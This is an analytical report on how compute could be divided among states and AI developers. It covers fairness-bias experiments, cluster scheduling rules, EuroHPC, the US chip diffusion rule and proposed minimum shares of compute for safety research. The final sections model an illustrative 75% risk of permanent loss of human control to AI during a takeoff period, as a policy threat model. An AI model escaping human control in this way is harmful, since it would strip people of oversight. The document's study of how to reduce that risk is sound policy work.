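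The choice of rule matters even when everyone gains. In the earlier game, a referee doubles whatever ten players put into a pot, divides it equally and holds everyone to the lowest pledge. Now five players have $20 and five have $10. If everyone must give the same number of dollars, they can all give $10, and the richer players finish with $30 and the poorer ones with $20. If everyone must give the same percentage, they can all give everything, and each finishes with $30. Each richer player gains $10 under either rule, but under the percentage rule each poorer player gains $20, and some people would call that unfair.

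Parties can combine principles to keep the main contributors in the pool. State A would probably not give 70 units to a pool that returned nothing, unless it thought of the pool as aid. But if pooling let 100 units do the work of 120, the states could return what each put in, then divide half of the extra 20 by contribution and half by need. A would get 77, B about 30 and C about 13, so all three would get more than they put in. C, with 60% of the people, would still get only 11% of the output. If parties need different mixes of processors and memory, equal numbers of units may not be equal shares. Computer scientists address this problem with a rule called dominant resource fairness.

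### Why people favour the rule that suits them

People may object to the outcome of a division, meaning the shares themselves, or to the procedure used to set them. Most of the experimental evidence concerns outcomes, and much of it points to self-serving bias, the tendency to judge whatever benefits oneself as fair or likely.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1998) describes an early experiment by Messick and Sentis. Some participants were told that they had worked for 10 hours and another person for 7, and others were told the reverse. All learned that the person who worked 7 hours had earned $25, and they had to say what the person who worked 10 hours should earn. The average answer was $35.24 among those told they had worked 10 hours and $30.29 among those told they had worked 7.

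Strictly proportional pay would have been $35.71, and equal pay $25. People who had worked longer chose almost exactly the proportional amount, while people who had worked less chose an amount about halfway between the two. Both answers were defensible, and each favored the group that gave it.

This kind of bias can make negotiations fail. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and two colleagues tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the same file about a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. The students had 30 minutes to settle. Each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal, and if they never agreed, a judge's decision applied. The judge had read the same file and awarded $30,560, but the students did not know the amount.

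Before negotiating, each student privately wrote down what they thought was a fair settlement and a guess at the judge's award, with a bonus for an accurate guess. The students therefore had no reason to exaggerate their answers. Some learned which side they were on before reading the file, and the others only after reading it and writing down both answers.

Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reports that students who knew from the start whether they were playing the motorcyclist or the driver gave clearly different answers depending on their role. They also settled less often and took longer than students who learned their roles late. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, gives the plausible explanation that people find it easier to interpret new information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already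 made.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, whereas the original students had talked face to face. Pairs who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well competing explanations fit the data, mostly favoured the view that timing had no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication a success because the results pointed in the same direction and because the students' one-sided weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect. The bias is probably real, but learning one's role late probably prevents fewer failed talks than the first experiment implied.

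Biased predictions can stop a deal even when both sides would save money by agreeing. In an early model of lawsuits that Landeo describes, a case goes to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of the award exceeds the defendant's by at least their combined legal costs. The same applies to two developers who must agree on how to divide a pool worth 100 or go to arbitration. If each expects the arbitrator to give it 60, and arbitration would cost each of them 5, each will want at least 55, so they cannot agree. If arbitration cost each of them 12, each would accept 48, and they could settle.

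A fixed formula can reduce bias if it leaves little to interpret. Two developers dividing a pool by an audited count of chips will probably predict similar results. But if the agreement only requires shares to reflect "fair contributions", one may count chips and the other research staff. An agreed formula also does not remove the bias from the earlier argument over whether to use chips, population or need.

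### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff used the same lawsuit to test a remedy. Business students negotiated in 49 pairs for points towards their course grades, and all of them knew their roles from the start. In 23 of the pairs, both students first had to list the weaknesses of their own case.

| | No list (26 pairs) | List of weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
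| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between their predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine pairs failed to settle without the list, and one failed with it. That difference is large, but the groups were small. The exercise asks people to think about evidence they might otherwise ignore. In earlier research by the same team, just telling people about the bias did not help. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were not.

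Listing the weaknesses of one's own case may also reduce bias in predictions more than in views about fairness. In another experiment, law students who did this became less biased in predicting what a judge would do, but their ideas of a fair settlement stayed biased. This matters for AI agreements because there may be no judge whose decision the parties could predict, so they would be arguing mostly about what is fair.

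Before talks on a formula begin, each government could still try the exercise with little effort by writing down the best arguments against the formula it prefers. Governments could also ask experts to compare formulas using figures for unnamed states, though experts would probably recognise the United States from its share of the chips. Settling the formula before the parties know their positions could help too, both because of the veil of uncertainty discussed earlier and for the same reason that learning one's role late helps.

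### From students to governments

The lawsuit experiments are limited evidence about how states negotiate. In the 1995 version, the entire $100,000 claim was worth $10 in real money. Two students negotiated once, for half an hour, and a judge's decision applied if they didn't settle. Participants may also have guessed what the experimenters wanted. Governments have specialist staff and much more at stake, and they may care about the precedent a deal would set. They also answer to voters or officials who have mostly heard one side of the argument, which could make the bias worse.

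Experience alone is unlikely to remove the bias. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff argue that to overcome it, negotiators would have to lose repeatedly and blame their own judgment instead of an unfair judge. They cite evidence that experienced trial lawyers may be biased too. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked both sides which other districts they considered comparable, and found that self-serving answers were linked to failed talks. The setting is closer to a negotiation between governments, but the study was not an experiment. As Autor notes, the answers may have been tactical, or something else may have caused both the disagreements and the strikes.

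The experiments show that people can read the same facts and sincerely disagree about what is fair, but they cannot show how often such disagreement would make talks between states fail, or how many of those failures a change in procedure would prevent.

Climate negotiations provide evidence about states themselves. In *On the self-interested use of equity in international climate negotiations* (2010), Lange, Löschel and colleagues surveyed people involved in climate policy around the world. They asked which fairness principles the European Union, the United States, Russia and the group of developing countries that includes China seemed to support, and compared the answers with estimates of what each principle would cost each party. The parties were generally seen as supporting the principles that would cost them less.

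The European Union was a partial exception, because respondents also saw it as a strong supporter of exempting poor countries. But Lange and colleagues found that this exemption would cost the EU much less than the United States or Russia, so the EU could support it at little cost. Respondents thought the EU was partly trying to be fair and to help the talks progress, while they attributed the positions of the other three to self-interest.

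Respondents also judged motives in a self-serving way. In a version of the paper published the year before, Lange and colleagues report that respondents gave kinder explanations for the behaviour of their own region and of regions that backed the principle they preferred.

Lange and colleagues also modelled fairness arguments as a source of bargaining power. Suppose A and B are equally strong and are dividing the surplus from cooperation. A argues for a principle that would give it 70%. If *s* is A's share and *k* is how hard A pushes the principle, the model predicts a division where the two sides' pulls balance:

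1/*s* + *k*(0.7 − *s*) = 1/(1 − *s*) + *k*(0.3 − (1 − *s*)).

The left side is A's pull and the right side is B's. A party pulls harder when its share is small, and the terms with *k* add a pull towards the 70–30 division. If *k* is zero, each gets half. If *k* is 4, A gets about 60%. If B then argues just as hard for an equal split, A gets about 57%. The value of 4 is arbitrary, since the force of an argument has no unit of measurement, but the example shows why a party would want a respectable principle that supports its claim. The model also implies that a party may support a principle that hurts it if the principle hurts a powerful rival more.

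The model assumes that such arguments are purely tactical. The survey cannot test this, because it measured what people thought governments supported, and a government that sincerely believed in a principle that would cost it little would look the same as a cynical one. The distinction matters because a sincerely biased government may change its mind after listing the weaknesses in its own case, while a cynical one already knows them and would need a better share or some other concession.

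### Claims that outlive the agreement

Parties may also feel entitled to shares they were promised under earlier terms, even when those terms can no longer be met. This is likely with compute, because chips lose value and power shortages can make old promises impossible to keep. In an experiment reported in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining* (Gächter and Riedl, 2002), claims people had acquired earlier affected their opening offers, how long they bargained, what they conceded and whether they agreed. Gächter and Riedl argue that such claims act as a "moral property right" even where they have no legal force.

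Developer A, which was promised 80 units, might regard an offer of 50 as a loss of 30, while a newcomer might be pleased with the same 50. Dezső and Loewenstein (2019), in *Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations*, add that an unequal history between two parties can lead to self-serving beliefs about a fair settlement. A pool could reduce the problem by promising percentages instead of fixed amounts, or by stating in advance which rule would apply in a shortage.

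Experiments with the ultimatum game weaken the general idea that people reliably respect whatever others have earned. In this game, one player proposes a division of some money, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. Researchers had long believed that proposers offered less when they had earned their position. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three experiments with more than 1,250 participants, none of which reproduced this effect. The result does not refute Gächter and Riedl, because earning the right to make an offer is different from holding a claim to a share.

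### Who writes the formula

Whether a procedure is fair is a separate question from whether it produces equal shares. If three developers draw lots for a month of exclusive use of a cluster, two get nothing, but none of them has much reason to complain about the draw. If the strongest developer imposes equal shares without asking the others, they may resent it. With a formula, the parties can judge both how officials apply it and who wrote it, since officials may impartially apply a formula that a few powerful states wrote alone.

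Wiaterek and Snoeij worry about this kind of power in AI benefit sharing. They argue that sharing may "mirror dependency" and leave control of AI with the United States and China. Many countries in what they call the Global Majority, broadly those outside the rich West, want their own AI industries and control over the technology. They cite global health as a warning. Poorer countries provide genetic material for research but usually get no share of the resulting products, such as those for pandemics, despite several international agreements.

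The objection applies strongly to fixed formulas. Suppose state A writes a rule that gives C free hours on machines in A's territory. C might prefer fewer hours and some chips of its own, but no weighting of population and need would provide them, because A has already decided that the parties will divide only hours. The formula could divide those hours neutrally and still leave C dependent on A. Because the rule is meant to last, C would also have few chances to change it.

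Supporters of fixed rules can reply that a published rule protects weak parties from pressure in individual cases. In the earlier example, C put 5 units into the pool and got about 13 out. If A decided each year whether to let C in, it could ask for something in return, such as a vote at the United Nations or a promise not to buy Chinese chips. C might agree to anything worth less than the 8 extra units. Under a published rule, A would have to break the rule openly or change it for everyone to exclude C. The danger is realistic, since Wiaterek and Snoeij themselves say that rivalry between the United States and China is increasing the pressure on other countries as they choose allies and suppliers.

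A fixed rule protects a weak party only as far as that party can stop others from changing it. OpenAI's profit cap and the IMF's quota formula were both public, but neither gave the parties it would benefit a way to enforce it. A weak state could end up with no say in writing the rule and no protection when a powerful state wants to set it aside.

The objection and the reply are partly compatible because they concern different decisions. Recipients could vote on the formula and its revisions, while officials calculated the monthly shares without a vote. Recipients could also have the right to appeal against bad data and to take their share as money or chips instead of compute hours. These powers would make the first agreement slower to reach, as the tuna commission's long talks suggest, and would give A more reason to set up a smaller pool without C.

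Taking part in the talks may not help a state much if it has no bargaining power. Under the Nash solution, a state that adds nothing to the surplus has no surplus to share. Wiaterek and Snoeij therefore suggest that countries look for leverage and coordinate with each other. India, for example, is a large market for American AI companies and might make access to it conditional on better terms for sharing AI.

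Whether a weak state should accept a formula it did not write depends on its alternatives. If the alternative is a separate deal with the United States or China, the formula may leave it less exposed to pressure. If it could negotiate as part of a group of states, it might do better to refuse and ask to help write the formula.

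## Rules already applied to AI compute

There are three main precedents for a formula that divides compute. Computer scientists have written rules for sharing a cluster among its users, European governments divide time on supercomputers they buy together, and in January 2025 the United States published a cap on the AI chips that most other countries could import. Only the European rule came from an agreement between states.

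### Clusters whose users need different things

Computing jobs use several resources at once, in different proportions. If two users each get half of a cluster's processors and half of its memory, one may run out of memory while some of its processors sit idle, and the other may have the opposite problem.

*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule for sharing a cluster among users who need different mixes of resources. A user's dominant resource is the one for which their tasks take the largest fraction of the cluster's total. The scheduler, the software that assigns tasks to machines, runs the next task from the user with the smallest share of their dominant resource, and continues until a resource runs out.

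In one example, users A and B share 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, or a ninth of the processors and two ninths of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so B's dominant resource is processors. Either user can go first.

| Next task goes to | A's share of memory | B's share of processors | Processors in use | Gigabytes in use |
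|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |
| A | 2/9 | 1/3 | 4 | 5 |
| A | 4/9 | 1/3 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 4/9 | 2/3 | 8 | 10 |
| A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 9 | 14 |

A runs three tasks and B runs two, and each has two thirds of the resource it needs most. Four gigabytes of memory are left over, but neither user can use them because no processors are free. Each user runs a third more tasks than if they had split the cluster in half, which would have given A enough memory for 2.25 tasks and B enough processors for 1.5.

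Ghodsi and colleagues proved that a user cannot gain by lying about what its tasks need. Suppose B claims to need 6 gigabytes per task instead of 1. Memory then runs out first, and if tasks are divisible, B gets 1.5 tasks instead of 2. If B claims to need 2 processors per task rather than 3, it gets 6 processors, which is still enough for only two real tasks.

Users have tried this kind of cheating under other rules too. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could guarantee to keep them busy. Users then added infinite loops to their code.

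The proof depends on users needing resources in fixed proportions, so that more memory is worthless to A without another processor. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, studied the rule under the same assumption. They found that it can leave the users' total benefit well below the maximum, but so can any rule that meets even one of three basic requirements, such as ensuring that users can't gain by lying. The assumption is only roughly true of AI developers, who can often train a model on fewer chips by taking longer.

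The rule also takes the list of users as given. If B opens a second account under another name, the scheduler treats B as two users and gives each of the three accounts an equal dominant share. B's two accounts then run 2.4 tasks between them instead of 2, and A's tasks fall from 3 to 1.8. A consortium would therefore need an eligibility criterion that counts companies under common ownership as one user.

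On many AI clusters, the scarce resource is the AI chips. If chips are every user's dominant resource, dominant resource fairness gives each user the same number of chips. Several open-source schedulers offer versions of this rule, including Mesos and add-ons for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. Other clusters use Slurm, a scheduler common on supercomputers. It lets administrators assign each group a share, and it lowers the priority of groups that have recently used more than their share. Groups therefore gain priority while they wait, which doesn't happen under the basic form of dominant resource fairness.

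None of these schedulers determines how much each group deserves. Dominant resource fairness has a weighted version in which one user can count for twice as much as another, but somebody has to choose the weights. Inside a company, managers can set the weights and change them when priorities change. Independent developers would have to agree on the weights, and they would probably disagree about whether to base them on chips supplied, money or something else. Chips are also harder to divide for large training runs, because a developer that needs 10,000 at once may get little use from 5,000.

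### Supercomputers that states pay for together

European governments have agreed to divide time on some of their supercomputers according to who paid for them. The EU and participating states buy these machines through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Under its 2021 regulation, the EU gets time on a machine in proportion to its share of the cost, up to half of the time on the most powerful machines. The host state, or the group of states that paid together, gets the rest. On LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, the EU controls half of the time, and the countries in the group divide the other half according to their contributions.

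Suppose a machine costs €200 million over its lifetime. The EU pays €100 million, the host pays €60 million, and two partners pay €30 million and €10 million. They get 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the hours. Because the shares are percentages, nobody has to revise them when the machine ages or breaks down for a week.

This rule divides compute by contribution, but researchers can apply for part of the EU's half whatever their own government paid. Applicants who only want to test or tune software mostly face a technical check, while large scientific projects go through peer review. In 2025 EuroHPC also opened a separate route for companies that want to use its machines for AI. Requests for up to 50,000 chip-hours (about 100 chips for three weeks) get a quick decision, and larger ones get a fuller evaluation.

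Setting each state's share is more objective than choosing projects. Auditors can check what each state paid, though they may have to estimate the value of contributions such as a building. Reviewers have to judge which projects are best, and two panels could reasonably choose different ones. Their choices determine which applicants get hours but don't change any state's share. Governments may find this discretion easier to accept when their shares are already fixed.

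*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists EuroHPC as one way communities hold AI resources in common. The paper applies principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew from long-lasting fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. One is that a shared resource is more stable if what members take is in line with what they contribute. Another is that people affected by the rules can help change them. EuroHPC's division of computing time fits the first principle well. EuroHPC partly fits the second, since the participating states sit on its governing board but individual researchers do not.

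EuroHPC also avoids most of the difficulty of keeping a rule in force for decades. States decide how much to pay for each new machine, so a government that wants more can pay for a larger share of the next one without reopening the division of older machines. Each division only has to last several years, until the machine is out of date. The drawback is that governments must negotiate over money for every machine, and a poor state cannot use the formula to get more than it can afford.

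The US counterpart, the National AI Research Resource, allocates time to US researchers by reviewing their project applications rather than by contribution. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in January 2024 with computing time and other resources from government agencies and companies. The first awards, in May 2024, went to 35 projects. Project review is easier to set up than a formula because the donors expect no fixed share in return, but it doesn't entitle a university to any time the following year.

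### The American cap on chip exports

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, was the largest attempt so far to divide compute by rule. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May.

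The bureau required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with some exceptions. Companies based in the United States and 18 of its allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could generally buy chips in those countries without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The bureau would normally deny licences for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. The remaining countries, about 120 of them, formed a middle group, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025).

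The limits for the middle group were in units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units. Buyers could get chips in four ways:

| Route | Limit | Approximate limit in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million units a year for each company | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million units for each country over 2025–27 | 50,000 |
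| National authorisation for a company based outside the embargoed countries | 633 million units in each country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal authorisation for a company based in the United States or a listed ally | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one country and 25% in the whole group | Depends on the company |

Poland was in the middle group. If a Polish hospital chain wanted 1,000 H100s, it could certify that it was within its yearly limit and buy them without a licence. A Polish cloud company that wanted 20,000 would need a licence, which the bureau would approve by default, and the purchase would use up 40% of Poland's cap. Once licensed sales reached the cap, the bureau's policy was to refuse further licences. A Polish company that wanted 100,000 could seek a national authorisation, which would allow that many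 from the last quarter of 2025. To get one, the company would have to meet security standards and disclose any business with the governments or armed forces of embargoed countries.

The country cap was less strict than it looks because the bureau counted only licensed chips towards it. This excluded small orders and chips bought by authorised companies. Three companies with national authorisations could together install almost a million H100s in one country by 2027. The cap mainly limited buyers who had not agreed to the security conditions, which gave them a reason to agree.

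US-based companies with a universal authorisation also could not put more than half of their AI computing power abroad. In exchange, they could build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries without seeking a new licence for each shipment.

The bureau required licence applicants to show a purchase order for actual chips, and most licences lasted only a year, so companies couldn't reserve part of a country's cap in case they needed it later. Chips that broke or moved elsewhere stopped counting towards the cap.

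Shell companies were a greater danger, like second accounts on a shared cluster. The bureau applied the small-order limit to each ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not get more chips by openly creating subsidiaries, but could do so by setting up organisations that seemed independent. Ten of them, each buying the maximum for three years, would get slightly more chips than the country's entire cap. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) raised the same concern and proposed cutting the small-order limit to about 300 H100s per company, then doubling it each year for three years.

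A middle-group government could double its country's cap by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not publish a test for these assurances, so governments would have had to negotiate them. The bureau's list of countries that had qualified was blank when it issued the rule and still blank in its *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), last updated on 24 January.

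### Equal caps for unequal countries

Every middle-group country had the same cap of about 50,000 H100s, or roughly one for every 28,000 people in India and one for every eight in Iceland. The cap did not depend on population, need or contribution. It was only a ceiling, and countries still needed buyers who could afford the chips. Carnegie thought the cap was enough for much of the commercial use in most countries, but expected India to reach it quickly and recommended a higher one.

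The cap was also fixed for three years, so 50,000 H100s would have become a smaller share of the world's compute as the total grew. The limit for companies with national authorisations allowed better for growth, because it was due to rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. The bureau set that limit about a year behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. The limits for companies with universal authorisations were percentages, so a company that doubled its chips could also double the number it placed in India.

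The caps do fairly well on the four tests of objectivity. Officials can calculate a chip's processing performance from its specifications and add up the purchase orders without a political vote. Tracking the chips after delivery is much harder. The bureau cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips.

The country groups do worse. The bureau said that the listed allies had measures to stop chips from being diverted, and an environment in which companies would use AI to advance interests those countries shared with the United States. It gave no threshold for either, so another official could not have worked out the list from the stated reasons. Carnegie objected that the list left out Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, which it said posed little risk of smuggling, and that the rule included no stated way for a country to move into the favoured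 group.

Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" on the day it came out, as reported in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). It argued that the rule would burden companies with bureaucracy and weaken America's technological lead. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said when announcing the rule that it would help keep the most advanced AI away from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. Carnegie supported the basic structure but thought some of the limits did little for security. For example, it would have dropped the 7% limit and kept the 25% one.

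### A rule withdrawn before anyone had to follow it

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule. It told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime and said a replacement would follow, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Older controls stayed in place, including licence requirements for China and most of the Middle East.

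One state imposed the diffusion rule on the others and soon withdrew it, so the rule is better evidence of whether such rules can be administered and will last than of whether states would agree to them. India and Israel complained about their treatment, but neither had a vote on the rule or a contract that would have prevented its repeal. US law also did little to slow the change, since the bureau could issue the rule without consulting the public first and the next administration could suspend it with an announcement.

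The evidence is limited even on whether the rule could be administered. The bureau showed that officials can write numerical limits for more than a hundred countries and a procedure for applying them. But it never had to refuse a licence because a country had reached its cap, or find out whether ten small buyers were really one. The rule was also 168 pages long. One of its explanatory passages describes a count of licensed chips by calendar year, while the binding text describes a running total from 2025. The difference would have mattered a great deal to a country near its limit.

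The Trump administration turned to promoting exports and making individual deals. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A presidential order published in the Federal Register (2025) then gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI technology. In November the department authorised the Emirati firm G42 and the Saudi firm Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

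The administration still made some use of formulas. In January 2026 the bureau agreed to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. One condition was that the volume of a product shipped to China could not exceed half the volume sold to customers in the United States. Unlike the diffusion rule's fixed country caps, this limit rises as US sales grow. Officials can still refuse a sale that falls below the limit.

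The bureau formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, a year and a half after dropping plans to enforce it. The replacement rule removed the small-order exception and the programme for authorised data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It has no country caps and mainly targets Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries because they cannot import them.

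A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in embargoed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work between linked sites, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds their capacity together. However, the published wording might allow a Chinese company to rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators.

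The bureau also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considered unusually likely to be used for diversion. Recipients based in the United States are exempt if they report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An exception for the UAE covers transactions that involve only certain pre-approved companies. By naming countries and companies instead of using a general formula, the government has kept much of its discretion.

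The new rule may not be settled either. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the bureau can designate more countries and will take comments until 19 January 2027. The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work on the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing it.

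### Dozens of negotiations

When the Trump administration was about to drop the diffusion rule, Carnegie warned that bilateral deals would require dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions. Carnegie expected the government either to accept poor terms or to block exports by accident. Four departments can review a licence application, and if they disagree, they can pass the dispute up to the president. Without a general policy, they might have the same dispute over every large order.

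When the administration dropped the diffusion rule, it also dropped the worldwide licence requirement, so most of the middle group needed neither a deal nor a licence. This avoided the situation described in the warning, in which a government requires licences for the whole world and bargains with each country for an exemption. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that exports to only about 40 countries needed licences before the November rule. The government avoided much of the paperwork by giving up control over most destinations.

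Carnegie's concern about delay looks reasonable in the cases where the US government did bargain. The Biden administration took months to help arrange a deal between Microsoft and G42, and never reached a broader agreement with the UAE. Under Trump, six months passed between the announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus and the authorisation for G42. Those delays may have had more to do with security concerns or politics than with a shortage of officials, and two Gulf states are too few to show what would happen with dozens of countries.

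The diffusion rule would still have involved negotiation and paperwork. Any middle-group government could have asked to double its cap, and the bureau expected about 800 additional filings, though these included routine export records as well as licence applications. The main advantage over separate deals was that a middle-group country would still have had its 50,000 H100s if talks failed, whereas a Gulf company with no licence could not import any advanced chips.

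Carnegie's prediction about smuggling has held up somewhat better. Carnegie expected new controls on Malaysia and Thailand to push smugglers to other places, perhaps elsewhere in Asia or in Latin America, forcing officials to add more countries. In November 2026 the bureau added Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. Because it added all five at once, this does not show that smugglers had moved as Carnegie predicted.

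The November rule should provide better evidence about the burden of deciding cases individually. Data centres that already serve companies from embargoed countries above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, and officials will review each application separately.

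## Proposed rules for dividing compute among uses and developers

The diffusion rule limited where chips could go but mostly left their owners free to decide what to run on them. Several recent proposals would restrict that choice. A minimum share reserves part of each developer's compute for a purpose such as safety research. A uniform limit sets the same cap for every developer, for example on the size of a training run. A trigger requires developers to move compute to other work only after some measurement passes a threshold.

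### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed the most detailed minimum shares in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). It suggests that the US government require frontier developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, the work of making models more powerful. Developers would still earn money from most of their chips, but they would build stronger models more slowly.

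The safety floor would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if developers used all of it for capability research. The government would raise it towards 25% once it seemed to advance safety without advancing capability much. Developers could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety organisations. Auditors with the same access as employees would check how each developer used its chips.

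These percentages are examples, and the government would adjust them as it measured how fast models were improving. Developers could therefore keep lobbying for different percentages, which would make the floors a weaker pre-commitment than Intelsat's formula.

The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the risk that each developer creates, as estimated by outside assessors, if this could be done well. Constant percentages provide most of their extra time early on, when models are less dangerous, and give a developer no credit for choosing a safer design. But a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. That would be harder with percentages that apply to every frontier developer and can be checked by auditors against records.

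In July 2023, OpenAI pledged in *Introducing Superalignment* to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge included no audit and no penalty for breaking it. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the research team, that OpenAI had never given the team that much compute and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

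The pledge also covered only compute secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's total compute tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 2% of the total by mid-2025.

### Who should give up the compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines whether extra compute for safety research should come from capability research or from serving customers. The preprint, by the economist who wrote the model of a two-state pause discussed earlier, describes a single developer that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers.

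The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. With the starting split, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of a permanent loss of human control. Gan took both numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered them only as illustrations. Both are assumptions, so every risk figure derived from them is conditional. Gan also ran the model with a starting risk of 25%.

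A regulator in the model wants to reduce the risk without costing customers more than 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The value of the service rises with the square root of the customers' compute. If their share falls from 45% to 35.2%, they keep

√(35.2 ÷ 45) = 88.5%

of the value, which just meets the limit. Safety research then gets 14.8% of the compute, and the risk falls from 75% to 57.7%. With a starting risk of 25%, it falls to 16.3%.

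If the compute comes from capability research instead, each percentage point delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days, which gives safety researchers more time before each more dangerous model arrives. At this point in the model, a unit of compute taken from capability research therefore reduces the danger 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But customers have to wait longer for better models, and for the compute that becomes free when the takeoff period ends and capability research is no longer needed.

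How much that wait costs depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use. If they can use all of it, their share jumps from 35.2% to 95% at the end, and the value of their service rises by √(95 ÷ 35.2) − 1 = 64%. Delay is then expensive, so customers should fund the extra safety work. But data centres built for training may be badly suited to serving customers. If customers can use only their original 45%, the value rises by 13%, and capability research should give up some compute too. The two sources are equally good when the rise is 34.3%, which corresponds to a customer share of

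35.2% × 1.343² = 63.5%.

This threshold is too sensitive to its assumptions to write into an agreement. It falls to 42.9% if customers' benefit from extra compute levels off more slowly than Gan assumed, and it rises above 100% if the benefit levels off much faster. In that case, capability research is the better source no matter how much compute customers can use.

Capability research is also the better source of extra safety compute in every case if it starts with more than 64% of the compute. Anthropic may be in this position, since its accounts show that at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. Gan concludes from these accounts that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the rest of the spending includes free users and internal use, so the share for research could be below 64%.

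The regulator can also reduce risk by changing the shares over time. Safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage. When customers bear the loss, Gan's best schedule starts with more than a third of the compute in safety research and cuts that share to 5% by the time capability has risen halfway, about 15 months in. Customers lose no more than with constant shares, but the risk falls to 51.0% instead of 57.7%. The AI Futures Project would do the opposite and start with a low floor, because auditors and developers would have to learn how to apply it. The two ideas are compatible if that learning happens before the takeoff period, and the group recommends piloting a safety floor of 5% to 20% in advance.

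### Choosing shares early

A fixed rule requires the regulator to choose the shares before anyone knows how well safety research will work. Gan tests how much this worsens the outcome, using 13 versions of the model. In some, safety research is less productive, or its findings lose value as AI models improve. In others, the danger continues after the takeoff period. Gan compares the result of using one set of constant shares in every version with the result of using the best constant shares for each.

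In the ten versions where safety work does not also advance capability, early commitment adds at most 0.28 percentage points of risk. The regulator knows in advance what each set of shares will cost customers, because that cost does not depend on whether safety research succeeds. The ranking of the affordable options also changes little.

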